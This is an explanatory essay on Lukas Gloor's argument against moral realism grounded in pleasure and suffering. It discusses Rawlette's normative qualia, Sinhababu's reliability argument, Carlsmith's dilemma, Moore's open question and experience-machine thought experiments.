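# Lukas Gloor's case against moral realism based on pleasure and suffering

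## How could the way pain feels make it objectively bad?

"Dismantling Hedonism-inspired Moral Realism" is an essay by Lukas Gloor on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It is the seventh of nine posts in which Gloor argues against objective morality. Gloor (2022) announced the finished sequence in *Moral Anti-Realism* on 2 April of that year and recommended the seventh post mainly to readers who hold the view it criticizes. Gloor concludes that nobody can establish a morality binding on everyone by looking inward at how good pleasure feels or how bad pain feels. In Gloor's view, people may still adopt pursuing pleasure and relieving suffering as their own values, but those who also care about other things are not making a mistake.

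When someone burns a hand on a stove, the badness of the pain seems to be part of the feeling itself, not something they decide on or learn from other people. Some philosophers accept this appearance as accurate and base an ethics on it. Gloor rejects their view.

### What Gloor would count as moral realism

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines moral realism as the view that moral judgments can be true or false, that at least some are true, and that their truth does not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices. On this view, "slavery is wrong" is like "the Earth orbits the Sun", which was true before anyone believed it. Gloor is an anti-realist, but does not think that every moral view is acceptable. Gloor describes morality as "real" but under-defined, meaning that some moral questions have several defensible answers and no further fact singles out one of them.

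Realists disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, much as facts about water turned out to be facts about H2O. On their view, "good" might refer to pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are something further. They can agree that needless cruelty is always wrong but deny that being wrong is the same thing as being needlessly cruel. Gloor sees problems for both views. Naturalists can easily fit morality into the world that science describes, but they risk ending up with facts that nobody needs to care about. Non-naturalists preserve morality's authority, but they have to explain what these extra facts are and how anyone could learn about them.

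The valence of an experience is how good or bad it feels. A warm bath has positive valence and a toothache has negative valence. Hedonist axiology is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences are good or bad in themselves. On this theory, friendship, knowledge and freedom matter only because of the experiences they bring about. A person can hold this theory without being a moral realist if they care only about pleasure and suffering and regard that as a fact about themselves. Gloor doesn't object to that, but he rejects the claim that hedonist axiology is true for everyone, including people it doesn't appeal to.

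Philosophers use "moral realism" for many positions, some so weak that accepting them would change nobody's plans. Gloor therefore set a test in the first post of the sequence. He would call himself a realist if nearly all philosophically minded people, reflecting under ideal conditions, judged the question of what is good for others precise enough to answer and arrived at the same detailed answer. They would have access to everything they could coherently ask for, including a well-intentioned superintelligent AI to consult. The answer would have to say which beings count morally, whether creating new happy beings is good, and how to add up value in an infinite universe. Gloor admits that nobody can run this test with present technology. He also leaves open a non-naturalist route to realism, in which someone persuades him that irreducible moral facts make sense and bind any rational agent.

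This is a stricter standard than the three-part definition, since a claim can be true without everyone coming to see it. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* explains that realists who accept a commitment to convergence have to hold that most moral disagreement is not fundamental, and that reasonable people could in principle settle it by argument. But the test seems fair for the hedonists Gloor has in mind, because they believe that the evidence for their ethics is present in every mind that has ever been in pain. If so, careful people who look for it ought to find it.

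### Goodness as something felt

Joe Carlsmith's *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) criticises the same position as Gloor. According to Carlsmith, its defenders claim that people have direct access to the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain, but not to any other candidate for value. This access is usually called direct acquaintance, the supposedly immediate knowledge a person has of what their own experience is like. The 80,000 Hours podcast page *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things* gives an example. Someone looking at a painting may be wrong that it is red, but cannot be wrong that it looks red to them. Similarly, they may be wrong that the painting is valuable in itself, but cannot be wrong about the pleasure they feel when looking at it or, more contentiously, about the goodness of that pleasure.

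This idea is attractive because it would solve an old problem about how people could know what is valuable. Suppose fairness is valuable in itself. If nothing connects its value to people's belief that it is valuable, then those who believe it are right only by luck. Pleasure seems to be an exception, because it is already in the mind of the person judging its value.

Sharon Hewitt gives the fullest version of the argument in her 2008 doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, which Gloor quotes. She has since published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, and she developed the dissertation into a 2016 book, *The Feeling of Value*. Rawlette thinks that earlier realists did not explain what makes the concept of goodness objectively apply to anything, or how anyone could know what it applies to.

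Patients on morphine or oxycodone often report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. Doctors have recorded the same effect after prefrontal lobotomies and after damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the brain. Rawlette infers that ordinary pain has at least two ingredients, a sensation of burning, stabbing or throbbing and a feeling of badness, which the drugs take away. She calls feelings of this second kind normative qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red, and normative qualia are those that are themselves goodness or badness. The medical cases do not quite establish that normative qualia exist. They show that the sensation can occur without the second ingredient, but that ingredient might be only the urge to make the sensation stop. The philosopher Richard Hall has used the same cases to argue that pain is not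 bad in itself.

Rawlette therefore needs a reason to think that the second ingredient is a feeling, and specifically a feeling of *badness*. She asks readers to imagine a scientist listing every quality of human conscious experience. After recording the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that are hard to describe, and eventually finds that the only accurate word for one is "good" or "positive", and for the other "bad" or "negative". If that is right, a purely descriptive account of conscious experience already contains evaluative words. Philosophers since David Hume have doubted that anyone can derive statements about how things ought to be from statements about how they are. Rawlette replies that each of these two qualities is both descriptive and evaluative.

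How much this proves depends on why the scientist ends up using those words. Every basic quality of experience is hard to describe in other terms. As Rawlette points out, nobody can convey red to a person blind from birth. "Red" is just the label people use for that quality, and "good" may also be just a label, borrowed from moral talk because no better word was available. A sceptical scientist might instead write "the quality people try to prolong". Rawlette would answer that this leaves out how the quality feels, just as giving a wavelength leaves out how red looks. She also denies that the shared word is a coincidence, since on her account people have the moral concept because they first had the feeling.

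Rawlette defends this by describing a creature that had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant. She told 80,000 Hours that it might still want and seek some things and avoid others, but it would have no experience that seemed to justify the wanting. She says pleasure has a feeling of "ought-to-be-ness", a sense that it is worth having, and that without this feeling nobody would have the concept of intrinsic goodness that people now use in moral decisions. On her view, pleasure and pain give the concepts of intrinsic good and bad their content. The view is called analytic hedonism because it holds that "intrinsically good" *means* having the felt quality that pleasant experiences share, and "intrinsically bad" means having the opposite quality, just as "bachelor" means unmarried man.

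This goes beyond what most hedonists have claimed. They usually say that pleasure has some nature of its own and is also good, whereas Rawlette does not treat its goodness as something additional. This is also the boldest step in the argument, because where a concept comes from does not settle what it means. Children may get the idea of number from counting their fingers, for example, but that does not make numbers fingers. G. E. Moore's open question argument challenges the same step, and Gloor disagrees with Rawlette's defenders about whether a view like this still counts as naturalism.

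If the step succeeds, basic moral facts are things that people observe, and anyone with a toothache is observing one. These facts would also be objective in the sense that realists need, even though pain exists only in minds. Hewitt's dissertation distinguishes dependence on a mind from dependence on a judgment, and defines a realist as someone who holds that something other than people's value judgments makes those judgments true or false. If a man in agony sincerely believes that suffering is ennobling and that his own pain is therefore good, he is wrong about that pain on Rawlette's account, because the bad quality is in his experience whatever he believes about it.

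Rawlette derives a classical utilitarian ethics from this view. She holds that objects, actions and character traits have no intrinsic value, only the value of the experiences they tend to produce. A torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good, on this account, if it feels good, although the disposition to enjoy torture is one of the worst a person can have because of what it leads to. Different people find different things pleasant or painful, but whatever causes a person pain is still objectively bad for them in that respect. Because the badness of pain lies in how it feels, which includes nothing about who should respond to it, Rawlette thinks that each person's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. She concludes that we should pursue the greatest total balance of good experience over bad, since pursuing anything less would arbitrarily ignore some of that value.

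All of this requires pleasant experiences to have one quality in common, and unpleasant ones another. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Rawlette for 80,000 Hours, doubted that shame, jealousy, loneliness and the various kinds of physical pain share such a quality. Rawlette replied with evidence from neuroscience. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in the brains of animals, found that physical pain and intense sadness involve some of the same pathways, including a part of the brain stem called the periaqueductal gray. Opioid painkillers, oxytocin and endorphins reduce both pain and the distress of animals separated from their group. Elsewhere Rawlette cites the physiologist Michel Cabanac, whose subjects could rate very different pleasures and displeasures, bodily and mental, on one scale, and then tended to act in ways that gave the highest total.

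These findings make a common quality more plausible than it first sounds, but they do not establish it. Two experiences can involve the same part of the brain stem and still feel different in every respect. A brain that has to choose between food and company also needs a common measure for comparing them, but that measure may not be something the person or animal feels.

### Why trust introspection and nothing else

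Rawlette relies on an observation that her readers have to make for themselves. Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, reaches much the same conclusion by asking which ways of forming moral beliefs deserve trust. His unpublished 2010 paper, "The epistemic argument for hedonism", compares noticing that pleasure is good with noticing that a lemon's yellow is bright. In Gloor's paraphrase, the paper argues that widespread moral disagreement shows most moral thinking to be unreliable, and that *if* moral realism is true and people can know moral truths, they can know them only through introspection. Gloor thinks the argument is circular because it assumes realism. Sinhababu's 2023 paper, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, sets out an argument of this kind in numbered premises and calls it the Reliability Argument.

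Premise R1 defines the reliability of a belief-forming process as the probability that the beliefs it produces are true. If 954 of every 1,000 beliefs a process produces are true, its truth ratio is 0.954, and someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should give it a 95.4 per cent chance of being true. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the true and false results of introspection or moral intuition. To avoid begging the question, Sinhababu wants to rate the sources of moral belief without assuming which moral beliefs are true. The definition suggests a way to do this. One can check how a process performs on non-moral questions, whether it leads people to contradict each other, and whether its history would make its reliability a strange coincidence.

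According to R2, introspection is reliable when it generates the belief that pleasure is good. People who attend to a sound correctly notice that the experience has volume, and Sinhababu says that attending to a pleasure likewise reveals that it is good. Since introspection is reliable about experience in general, it is probably reliable here too. What holds for one person's pleasure should also hold for anyone's, just as other people's experiences of sound have volume. Sinhababu compares this reasoning to Galileo's use of a telescope to study the sky. The telescope had been accurate about distant things on Earth, which was a reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter.

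Success with ships was good evidence about moons because both are bodies seen at a distance. Volume and brightness are features of how an experience seems, but an anti-realist doubts that moral goodness is another such feature. A long record of being right about volume does little to resolve that doubt.

R3 is the claim that no other source of moral belief is independently reliable. The word "independently" excludes processes that depend on moral truths from other sources. Trusting a wise friend works only if the friend is right, and logical inference passes on any errors in its premises. Sinhababu argues that the remaining sources, such as intuition, conscience and tradition, are unreliable because people have disagreed so widely about morality. Many societies have thought it right to wipe out their neighbours. The Book of Deuteronomy commands the Israelites to do so, and governments in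 the middle of the twentieth century killed millions of people in the belief that they were right. Processes that lead some people to approve of genocide and others to condemn it must produce many false beliefs. Sinhababu adds that natural selection shaped human moral thinking in ways that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. True beliefs about where to find food helped them do that, but it is much less clear why true moral beliefs would have.

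From R1 to R3 Sinhababu concludes that pleasure is *probably* the only good thing, then adds that the simplest explanation is that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, as water and H2O are. Even with "probably", the conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If intuition is unreliable, nobody has good evidence that friendship or knowledge is valuable in itself, but that is no evidence that they lack value. The argument for hedonism needs a further rule against believing in goods for which there is no reliable evidence. Sinhababu does consider whether there might be another small, reliable source of moral belief besides introspection, and answers that finding one would be a breakthrough but that present evidence points to none.

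The same essay contains a second case for hedonism, the Universality Argument. It starts from the idea that feelings such as hope and horror represent the world and, like eyesight, should represent it accurately. A picture or a quotation is accurate when it is the same as the original, so the only thing that pleasure could represent accurately for every possible being is more pleasure. Everyone should therefore be pleased about pleasure.

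### From measuring valence to claiming value

Someone can hold that pleasure and pain are real and measurable without drawing any moral conclusion. The Qualia Research Institute, which Michael Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson co-founded to study consciousness mathematically, is associated with a position called valence realism. On this view, an experience's valence, meaning how good or bad it feels, is a real and definite property, so there is a fact about whether one experience feels better than another and, in principle, by how much. Gloor's post does not mention the institute, and the connection is an inference from the subject matter. If felt goodness were moral goodness, a science of valence would also be a science of moral value.

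Johnson's Symmetry Theory of Valence is a conjecture about what this property is. It assumes that for any experience there is a mathematical object with exactly the same structure, and it proposes that the more symmetrical the object is, the more pleasant the experience. In mathematics, an object is symmetrical to the extent that it can be transformed, for instance by rotation or reflection, and remain unchanged. A circle is more symmetrical than a square because it looks the same after any rotation about its centre, while a square looks the same only after quarter turns. The conjecture is hard to test because it does not provide a way to write down the object that corresponds to a given experience.

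Suppose the symmetry theory is correct anyway, and engineers build an instrument that reads valence off a brain. One patient's reading is −3 and another's is −7. The second patient feels worse, and anyone who disagrees is mistaken. This is a discovery about what the patients' experiences are like, but it leaves open whether anyone ought to do anything about them, just as measuring a room's temperature can establish that it is cold without establishing that someone should heat it. Johnson says that the symmetry theory is not a theory of ethics. An anti-realist could accept the whole theory and use the instrument to decide whom to help first, while regarding the wish to help as a matter of what he or she happens to care about.

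Valence realism leads to moral realism only with the added premise that an experience with negative valence is, for that reason alone, bad in itself, whatever anyone thinks or wants. Rawlette tries to derive this premise from the meaning of "intrinsically bad", and Sinhababu from the reliability of introspection. David Pearce, a British philosopher who campaigns for using biotechnology to abolish suffering, asserts it outright. He claims that the pleasure-pain axis reveals a measure of value built into the world, so for him the reading of −7 is already a moral fact. Someone who rejects the premise can accept every number on the dial, agree that the second patient feels terrible, and still ask why that should count as a reason for someone who does not care.

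## Can a felt quality also be an objective value?

Rawlette claims that pleasure has what Gloor calls Objective Value, the value that a thing has in itself and not because anyone values it. Gloor objects that such value would make no difference to anything. He also suspects that experiences lack the intrinsic qualities that this value would have to consist of.

### A value that changes nothing

In his essay "Nothing Matters," the British philosopher R. M. Hare asked readers to picture two worlds. One has objective values built into its fabric. In the other those values have vanished, but people go on caring about the same things. Hare saw no difference between the two worlds, and Gloor takes this as a sign that the notion of Objective Value is empty. The philosopher Max Khan Hayward uses a similar thought to argue that believing non-naturalism is immoral. A non-naturalist has to hold that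 you could be right about every natural fact concerning your life with your partner and still be wrong that your partner matters, and Hayward thinks that holding this attitude betrays the partner.

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's dissertation answers Hare. She agrees that a hidden value with no connection to anyone's concerns would be superfluous. But she argues that people are part of the world, so a value built into the world could be a quality of what they feel. If that value vanished, every pleasure would vanish too, and people who burned a hand would feel the heat without minding it. Their concerns would change, whereas Hare's story requires them to stay the same.

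Hare could change the story to remove only the value of the feelings. Rawlette would have to call that impossible, just as nobody can remove all the bachelors and keep the unmarried men, so her reply depends on her definition of goodness.

In his own version of the objection, Gloor calls Objective Value a bedrock concept, meaning that nobody can explain it in terms from another domain. Chemical facts, by contrast, can be explained by facts about particles. Gloor argues that Objective Value therefore cannot influence how anyone acts. Suppose a woman decides that pleasure has Objective Value and rearranges her life around it. Something in her psychology convinced her of this and made her care about it, and it would have done so whether or not the value existed.

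A reader of Gloor's post made two replies to this objection. The first was that if naturalists are right, facts about value are natural facts and have effects like any others. The second was that some facts seem legitimate even though they have no effects. The reader's examples were the facts of mathematics and the fact that you ought not to put your hand in a fire if it would only hurt you. Gloor answered the first reply by saying that he had aimed the objection only at the non-naturalist defence of hedonism, so he and the reader might agree.

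The fire example is weak, because an anti-realist can explain it by the person's own wish not to get burned. The mathematical example is better, because it shows that a fact need not have effects. But it also raises the question of how anyone could know such a fact. Mathematicians at least have proofs, which can settle disagreements, and hedonists have nothing comparable.

Gloor's argument also has a gap. The look of red is a bedrock concept too by his definition, yet most people assume that how a traffic light looks is part of why drivers brake. If so, a quality that cannot be explained in other terms can still have effects. One way to close the gap is to deny that experiences have such qualities.

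### Badness, or an urge to get away

Gloor leans towards consciousness anti-realism, though he says his main objection to hedonism does not need it. On this view, there are no intrinsic felt qualities apart from what the brain is doing and disposed to do, so changing a person's reactions, memories or associated concepts changes the experience itself. Philosophers have imagined two people who behave identically although one sees green where the other sees red. A consciousness anti-realist thinks this makes no sense, because there is nothing left that could differ between the two. Similarly, on this view, if you took away everything a pain disposes a person to do, think and want, no badness would remain in it.

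Gloor supports this with a remark by Gary Drescher, another consciousness anti-realist, which the researcher Luke Muehlhauser summarised after an interview. Drescher suggests that humans have a built-in tendency to pursue some sensations and avoid others, and that they notice this tendency and mistake it for a property of the sensation, "intrinsic desirability". Someone who laughs at a joke might similarly suppose that funniness is a property of the joke.

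The same reader objected that a hedonist can be a reductionist about consciousness, since pain might be nothing more than brain activity and still be bad. The reader took Drescher's remark to explain how people could come to believe in intrinsic desirability even if it did not exist, and a similar explanation would cast doubt on intuitions against hedonism. Gloor accepted this reading of Drescher but maintained that normative qualia make little sense without realism about consciousness. That seems right about Rawlette's theory, which needs a felt quality of badness, but it does not apply to a hedonist who equates badness with some kind of brain process.

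Rawlette's evidence that the badness of pain is more than a disposition includes the morphine cases, though the philosophers Sharon Street and Christine Korsgaard would say that the drug removes only an attitude or an impulse. Street presents realists with a dilemma. If a sensation can be pain without anyone disliking it, realists have to call it bad even for someone who enjoys it. If disliking it is part of what makes it pain, its badness depends on an attitude. Hewitt replies that the dislike is itself a feeling, and that this feeling is bad whatever further attitude anyone takes to it.

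She then tries to rule out other candidates:

- **Avoidance behaviour.** People with a severed spinal cord pull a leg away from a harmful stimulus without feeling any pain.
- **A plan to escape.** Newborn babies cannot plan, but most people believe that they feel pain.
- **A state of the body.** In an experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, an injection of adrenaline changed people's mood only when their situation was also slightly cheerful or slightly irritating.

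She also describes a woman who smiled and laughed while a researcher stimulated a supposed pleasure region of her brain. One day the woman said angrily that she did not enjoy it at all.

One of Rawlette's examples comes from Paul Brand, who spent years developing artificial warning systems for people with leprosy. The disease had left his patients unable to feel pain in their hands and feet, so they injured themselves without noticing. Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that signalled when an action was doing harm, but the patients carried on despite the signal. A colleague told him the system would never work "unless the signal really hurts". Brand's team then built a version that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, but the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that the mind needs a marker for harm that is both felt and motivating in itself,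 and that the badness of pain is this marker.

These cases are good evidence against theories on which pain is only a reflex, a plan or a racing heart. They are much weaker evidence against Drescher's view, because he can say that humans have a built-in tendency to avoid pain but no such tendency to avoid a warning signal. The patients who switched off the painful device were trying to end the pain, even at the risk of losing a finger, as we would expect if they had a built-in aversion to it. Brand's experience shows that pain motivates people, but the dispute is about whether it also gives them, and everyone else, a reason to end it. The effects of morphine do not settle this either, since a consciousness anti-realist would say that the drug changes what patients feel by changing how they are disposed to react.

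Rawlette also suggests that red and yellow could be swapped in someone's mind without harm, since that person would still recognise bananas. If good and bad feelings were swapped, she thinks, decision-making might well break down. She presents this as an intuition, and it may help her opponents more than her. If a feeling cannot be separated from its effects on behaviour, that is some reason to think the effects are part of what the feeling is.

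### Is Rawlette a naturalist?

Another reader told Gloor that he had misclassified Rawlette's theory and that it is a form of naturalism. In the passage the reader quoted, Rawlette denies that pleasure gives people a glimpse of some further realm of value and says that goodness and badness "just are felt qualities". Gloor conceded that he had missed this and should have addressed it. He still thought that her concept of Objective Value was non-naturalist, because nobody can explain it in other terms and it goes beyond the everyday notion of being valued by someone. He suspected her of wanting both naturalism's easy fit with the world and non-naturalism's authority.

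Hewitt's dissertation gives each of them some support. The reader had called her theory "synthetic naturalism", but she rejects that view. Synthetic naturalists think people can discover what goodness is by investigation, as they discovered that water is H2O. Chemists could investigate water because they could already identify it as a clear, tasteless liquid. Hewitt objects that synthetic naturalists have no comparable way to identify goodness before they study it. Even if all careful thinkers called the same things good, that might only show that their minds work alike.

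She therefore makes the identity true by definition, a position she calls analytic descriptivism, and declines to say whether felt qualities are natural. She also agrees with G. E. Moore that nobody can define goodness in non-normative terms, because she thinks the felt quality is already normative. This makes goodness a bedrock concept in Gloor's sense, as he suspected. But it would be bedrock in the same way as the look of red, which may well have effects, so his argument about causes does not defeat her position.

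In a third comment, a reader defended Rawlette by arguing that people with no moral vocabulary would have to invent one to describe pleasure, and that value is pleasure just as water is H2O. The reader admitted that the argument was a bit circular. The comparison with water also relies on the kind of identity that Rawlette rejects. Gloor found this account more persuasive than his own attempt to state her view, but replied that "pleasure feels good" and "pleasure is good" are different claims.

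### Moore's open question

Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the best-known argument against definitions like Rawlette's. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "Is pleasure good?" would be the same question as "Is pleasure pleasant?", and anyone who knew the words could answer it at once. But people can wonder at length whether pleasure is good, so Moore concluded that the two words differ in meaning. Allan Gibbard has more recently made the same point with the sentence "Not all that is pleasant is good", which would contradict itself if the words meant the same but does not.

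Rawlette accepts the test but says it has to be about *intrinsic* goodness. If a child drinks a whole bottle of cough medicine because it tastes nice, something pleasant is not good, but only because "good" here includes the consequences. An ascetic who calls all pleasure bad may mean that something else always outweighs it. Others grew up hearing that pleasure was sinful, and they react to the word more than to the feeling. Rawlette thinks that once these confusions are cleared up, it sounds incoherent to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. If someone insisted on it, listeners would wonder which feelings the speaker meant.

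The distinction deals with the cough medicine, but her test sentence is too extreme to prove much. "Kindness is bad in every way" sounds almost as strange, and nobody infers from this that "good" means "kind". Gibbard has another explanation, which he applies to Philippa Foot's character who thinks clasping one's hands is good for no further reason. In Gibbard's view, this man understands the word "good" but has a crazy opinion about what to do. Someone who praised agony for its own sake could be crazy in the same way without contradicting himself.

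Rawlette's definition also has a consequence that her test sentences do not cover. If being intrinsically good *means* having the pleasant quality, then "knowledge is intrinsically good" should be as confused as "my married brother is a bachelor". Yet people who say that knowledge is intrinsically good seem to know what they mean. Hewitt leaves open whether such statements are coherent, but suggests that people make them because the thought of knowledge gives them a good feeling, and they attribute the goodness of the feeling to knowledge, much as they take the green in their experience to be in the grass. This explains how people could make such a mistake, but it is not evidence that they have made one.

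Moore's argument does not refute Rawlette's definition either. A correct definition can be far from obvious, and Moore himself later called his supposed proofs fallacious. Her definition remains a hypothesis about what people mean by "good", and it needs support. Hedonists often suggest that introspection provides it.

### Carlsmith's dilemma

Carlsmith published *Against meta-ethical hedonism* in December 2022, eight months after Gloor announced his finished sequence. In it, he grants hedonists much of what Gloor disputes. He lets them assume that people are directly acquainted with their own experiences and that all pleasures share a felt quality, even one that physics leaves out. He agrees that the belief that pleasure is good is unusually hard to doubt, but not that it has a better source than other moral beliefs. He counts anything purely descriptive as natural so that his argument covers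 every kind of hedonist, then argues that acquaintance doesn't help hedonists whether or not goodness is natural.

Suppose goodness is an extra property that happens to accompany pleasure, rather than the felt quality itself. Carlsmith asks what would change if it accompanied eating bricks instead. Nobody's brain would be any different, and people would still believe that pleasure is good. Their belief is therefore no evidence about which things are good. Acquaintance with pleasure doesn't provide that evidence either, since it reveals only how pleasure feels, which is one more description. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, can agree that pleasure feels good, and that nobody could be mistaken about that, without accepting that it *is* good.

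Carlsmith sees no reason to believe a reply that hedonists might make, that people who are acquainted with a pleasure are acquainted with all its properties, including its goodness. Acquaintance may include everything about how a pleasure feels, but on the non-naturalist view goodness is not part of how it feels. Hedonists could appeal instead to rational intuition, a supposed ability to grasp moral truths by thought alone, but then other people could also appeal to it in support of fairness or freedom.

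If goodness is natural, people don't have to reach a hidden realm to learn about it. Once they know that "good" refers to pleasure, they can find good things by finding pleasant ones. But it is difficult to show that the word refers to pleasure, as Carlsmith illustrates with a story. Phoebe, a physicist, has declared in writing that nobody may put her in an experience machine, a device that would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. Her neighbour Allan, who believes that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, drugs her, puts her in one and leaves an unconscious android with her family. Wendell, who lives across the street and sees all this, is convinced both that the pleasure of his hot bath is good and that Allan has done something terribly wrong, whatever the gain in pleasure.

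In the dialogue that follows, a hedonist tries to persuade Wendell to keep his belief about the bath and drop the one about Phoebe, on the grounds that Wendell is directly acquainted with the bath's pleasantness but not with any wrong done to Phoebe. When Wendell asks why that matters, the hedonist says that goodness is pleasantness by definition. Wendell doubts the definition, so the hedonist offers to send him a chapter of Rawlette's book. Wendell then asks whether he can know by direct acquaintance that the chapter is right. He cannot, because a theory about where people got a concept is not something anyone feels. Without the definition, to be acquainted with the bath's goodness is just to know that the bath is pleasant, which Wendell never doubted.

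This seems decisive against using acquaintance to show that pleasure has a better claim to be good than anything else. It does less damage to Rawlette's case, which, as Carlsmith recognises, rests mainly on her account of the concept. She can still defend that account by argument, but she can't appeal to introspection to favour it over rival accounts.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay noticed a further limit. People feel only their own pain, so they cannot learn by acquaintance that they have a duty to relieve anyone else's. Rawlette answers with a theory of personal identity. She holds that only a web of memories, desires and beliefs connects a person today with the same person next year, and that this link is too slight to make one's own future pain matter more than a stranger's. Even if she is right, she reached this conclusion by philosophical argument, and nobody could learn it just by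 feeling pain.

Carlsmith's argument addresses two gaps in Gloor's. The objection about causes applied only to non-naturalists, and consciousness anti-realism will not persuade readers who are sure that they have qualia. Carlsmith's dilemma also applies to naturalists and doesn't depend on any position on consciousness. Its target is narrower, though, since he leaves aside other arguments for hedonism that he finds interesting.

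Carlsmith sees some merit in the idea that value and consciousness are connected. People who think consciousness is not physical face an awkward question about why a physical mouth would say "I am conscious" *because* its owner is conscious. Non-naturalists face a similar question about "pleasure is good". Many people, including Carlsmith, find it hard to accept a purely physical account of consciousness, and those who reject one tend to assume that the question about consciousness has an answer, though nobody knows what it is. Perhaps the question about value has one too. Carlsmith calls this the mystery view. He thinks reducing both consciousness and value to natural facts is probably better, but he treats the mystery view as the main alternative.

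The mystery view gives little support to hedonism. Mathematics raises a similar puzzle about how people know facts that have no effects, so the answer may well apply to more than feelings. And if Wendell can know through some unexplained faculty that the pleasure of his bath is good, he might equally know through it that Allan wronged Phoebe.

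## Does introspection show what everyone should pursue?

Gloor would reject hedonism as a morality for everyone even if Rawlette is right that experiences have felt qualities and that all pleasures share a particular one. His main objection is that "pleasure is good" has two readings, and that hedonists defend the stronger one with evidence that supports only the weaker.

### Two readings of "pleasure is good"

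On the weaker reading, pleasure is always unobjectionable, other things being equal, and is often something people come to desire. Hardly anyone disputes this. On the stronger reading, people should pursue pleasure "with an optimizing mindset", other things being equal. Gloor spells this out in three claims:

- It would be a mistake not to value every pleasure.
- No state of mind without pleasure is desirable in itself.
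- More pleasure is always better than less.

Hedonists need the stronger reading. Gloor argues that introspection cannot support that reading, because the reading concerns how to behave towards pleasure in every part of life as well as how pleasure feels. A woman in a hot bath can tell that it feels delightful and that she wants it to continue. But she would have to examine states without pleasure to learn that none of them is worth having, and she would have to know something about other people to learn that anyone who passes up a bath is making a mistake.

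Carlsmith makes a different distinction, between how pleasure feels and whether anyone ought to promote it. Gloor's weaker reading is already mildly evaluative, so he can grant that introspection teaches people something about value and still deny that it leads to hedonism. Rawlette could appeal to her definition of "intrinsically good", but nobody can confirm a definition by paying attention to how a bath feels.

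Gloor offers himself as a counterexample. As long as no one else's life was at stake, he would prefer a short, easy life to working very hard to gain a happy life lasting millions of years. He says this is not laziness, since he works hard for altruistic goals and for people close to him. He also doubts that pleasure feels any different to him than it does to a hedonist. If he is right, two people can have the same experience and disagree about how much of it to seek.

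### How hedonists might have gone wrong

Gloor suspects hedonists of the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people's minds work like one's own. Someone strongly drawn to pleasure feels the attraction along with the pleasure and takes it to be part of what pleasure is, so it seems to them that anyone who knows what pleasure is like must feel the same attraction. Introspection cannot correct this mistake because it reveals only one's own mind. Gloor points out that many critics of hedonism are careful philosophers. He thinks it uncharitable to suppose that they cannot feel pleasure or have confused what is valuable in itself with what is valuable for its effects.

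A reader used this explanation against Gloor, suggesting that people who refuse to live in a simulated world may be treating their own feelings about reality as a property of reality. Gloor replied that the people he has in mind are describing what they care about, not saying that everyone should value real relationships as they do. The hedonists he criticizes, by contrast, are making a claim about everyone.

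He also thinks that many people find hedonism attractive because they already believe in moral realism. If there is one correct morality, people with very different intuitions must be able to agree on it, and a simple theory that overrides most of those intuitions looks like a good candidate. Its strange consequences then seem worth accepting, but someone who doesn't assume that a single correct theory exists has no reason to accept them.

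Gloor's example is Sinhababu's argument from the reliability of introspection, which works only for someone already confident that there are moral truths to know. Gloor argues elsewhere in his sequence that nobody can be confident in moral realism while unsure which morality is correct. Only people who already accept hedonism could therefore use Sinhababu's argument, which makes it circular in practice.

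That charge seems too strong. If introspection revealed that pleasure is good in the demanding sense, this discovery would support both realism and hedonism, and Sinhababu would not have to assume either. But a reader of his later essay pointed out that some people attend to their pleasures and still don't conclude that pleasure is good. Sinhababu distrusts intuition and conscience because they lead people to disagree, so he should count this disagreement against introspection too.

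### Pleasure as everyone's real goal

Hedonists can give up Objective Value and appeal to human nature instead. Gloor calls this the True Life Goal defence. On this view, people evolved to pursue rewarding experiences, so anyone who reflects carefully on what they want from life will recognise such experiences as their real aim. This defence relies only on facts about human motivation, so it avoids the objection that Objective Value could never affect anyone's behaviour.

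Gloor replies that the same facts support other answers. Natural selection also shaped people to reproduce, yet few people think their purpose in life is to leave as many descendants as possible. Many would say that their goal is to raise a loving family or to understand the universe. A hedonist has to explain why pleasure is a person's real goal and these are not. Gloor grants that careful thinkers might all have turned out to want only good experiences, and that their agreement would have largely met his test for realism, but he doesn't believe that people are like that.

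One sympathetic reader thought "pleasure" too narrow a word for what hedonists value, since love, a sense of meaning and even a feeling of rightness are also ways the brain marks something as valuable. In this reader's view, evolution happened to attach such feelings to sweet fruit, but the world would lose nothing if everyone came to enjoy plain boiled potatoes just as much. Replacing fruit this way is easy to accept, but Gloor's two thought experiments involve replacing someone like a husband or a friend, which is harder to accept.

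### "Authenticity" and "Reunion"

Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) suggests that at least some people care about more than how their lives feel. In Gloor's first version, "Authenticity", all involuntary suffering has ended and ordinary life is excellent. You and the people you love may each enter a machine that offers something even better. For example, if you have always wanted to live in a forest with your partner and closest friends, the machine simulates that life, and a version of Gandalf brings you an adventure whenever you start to get bored. You make your own choices but forget that the machine is scripting events around you. Your companions are subroutines that seem more exciting and more compatible with you than the real people ever were, but they have a point of view only while you are with them.

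People who find meaning in helping others may refuse to enter the machine because nobody in it needs them. Gloor adds that hedonism arguably commits us to a rather narcissistic view of our loved ones, in which we love them for how they make us feel. He also argues the opposite, that someone who stays outside may be the self-absorbed one for insisting that their existing relationships are special when better ones are available.

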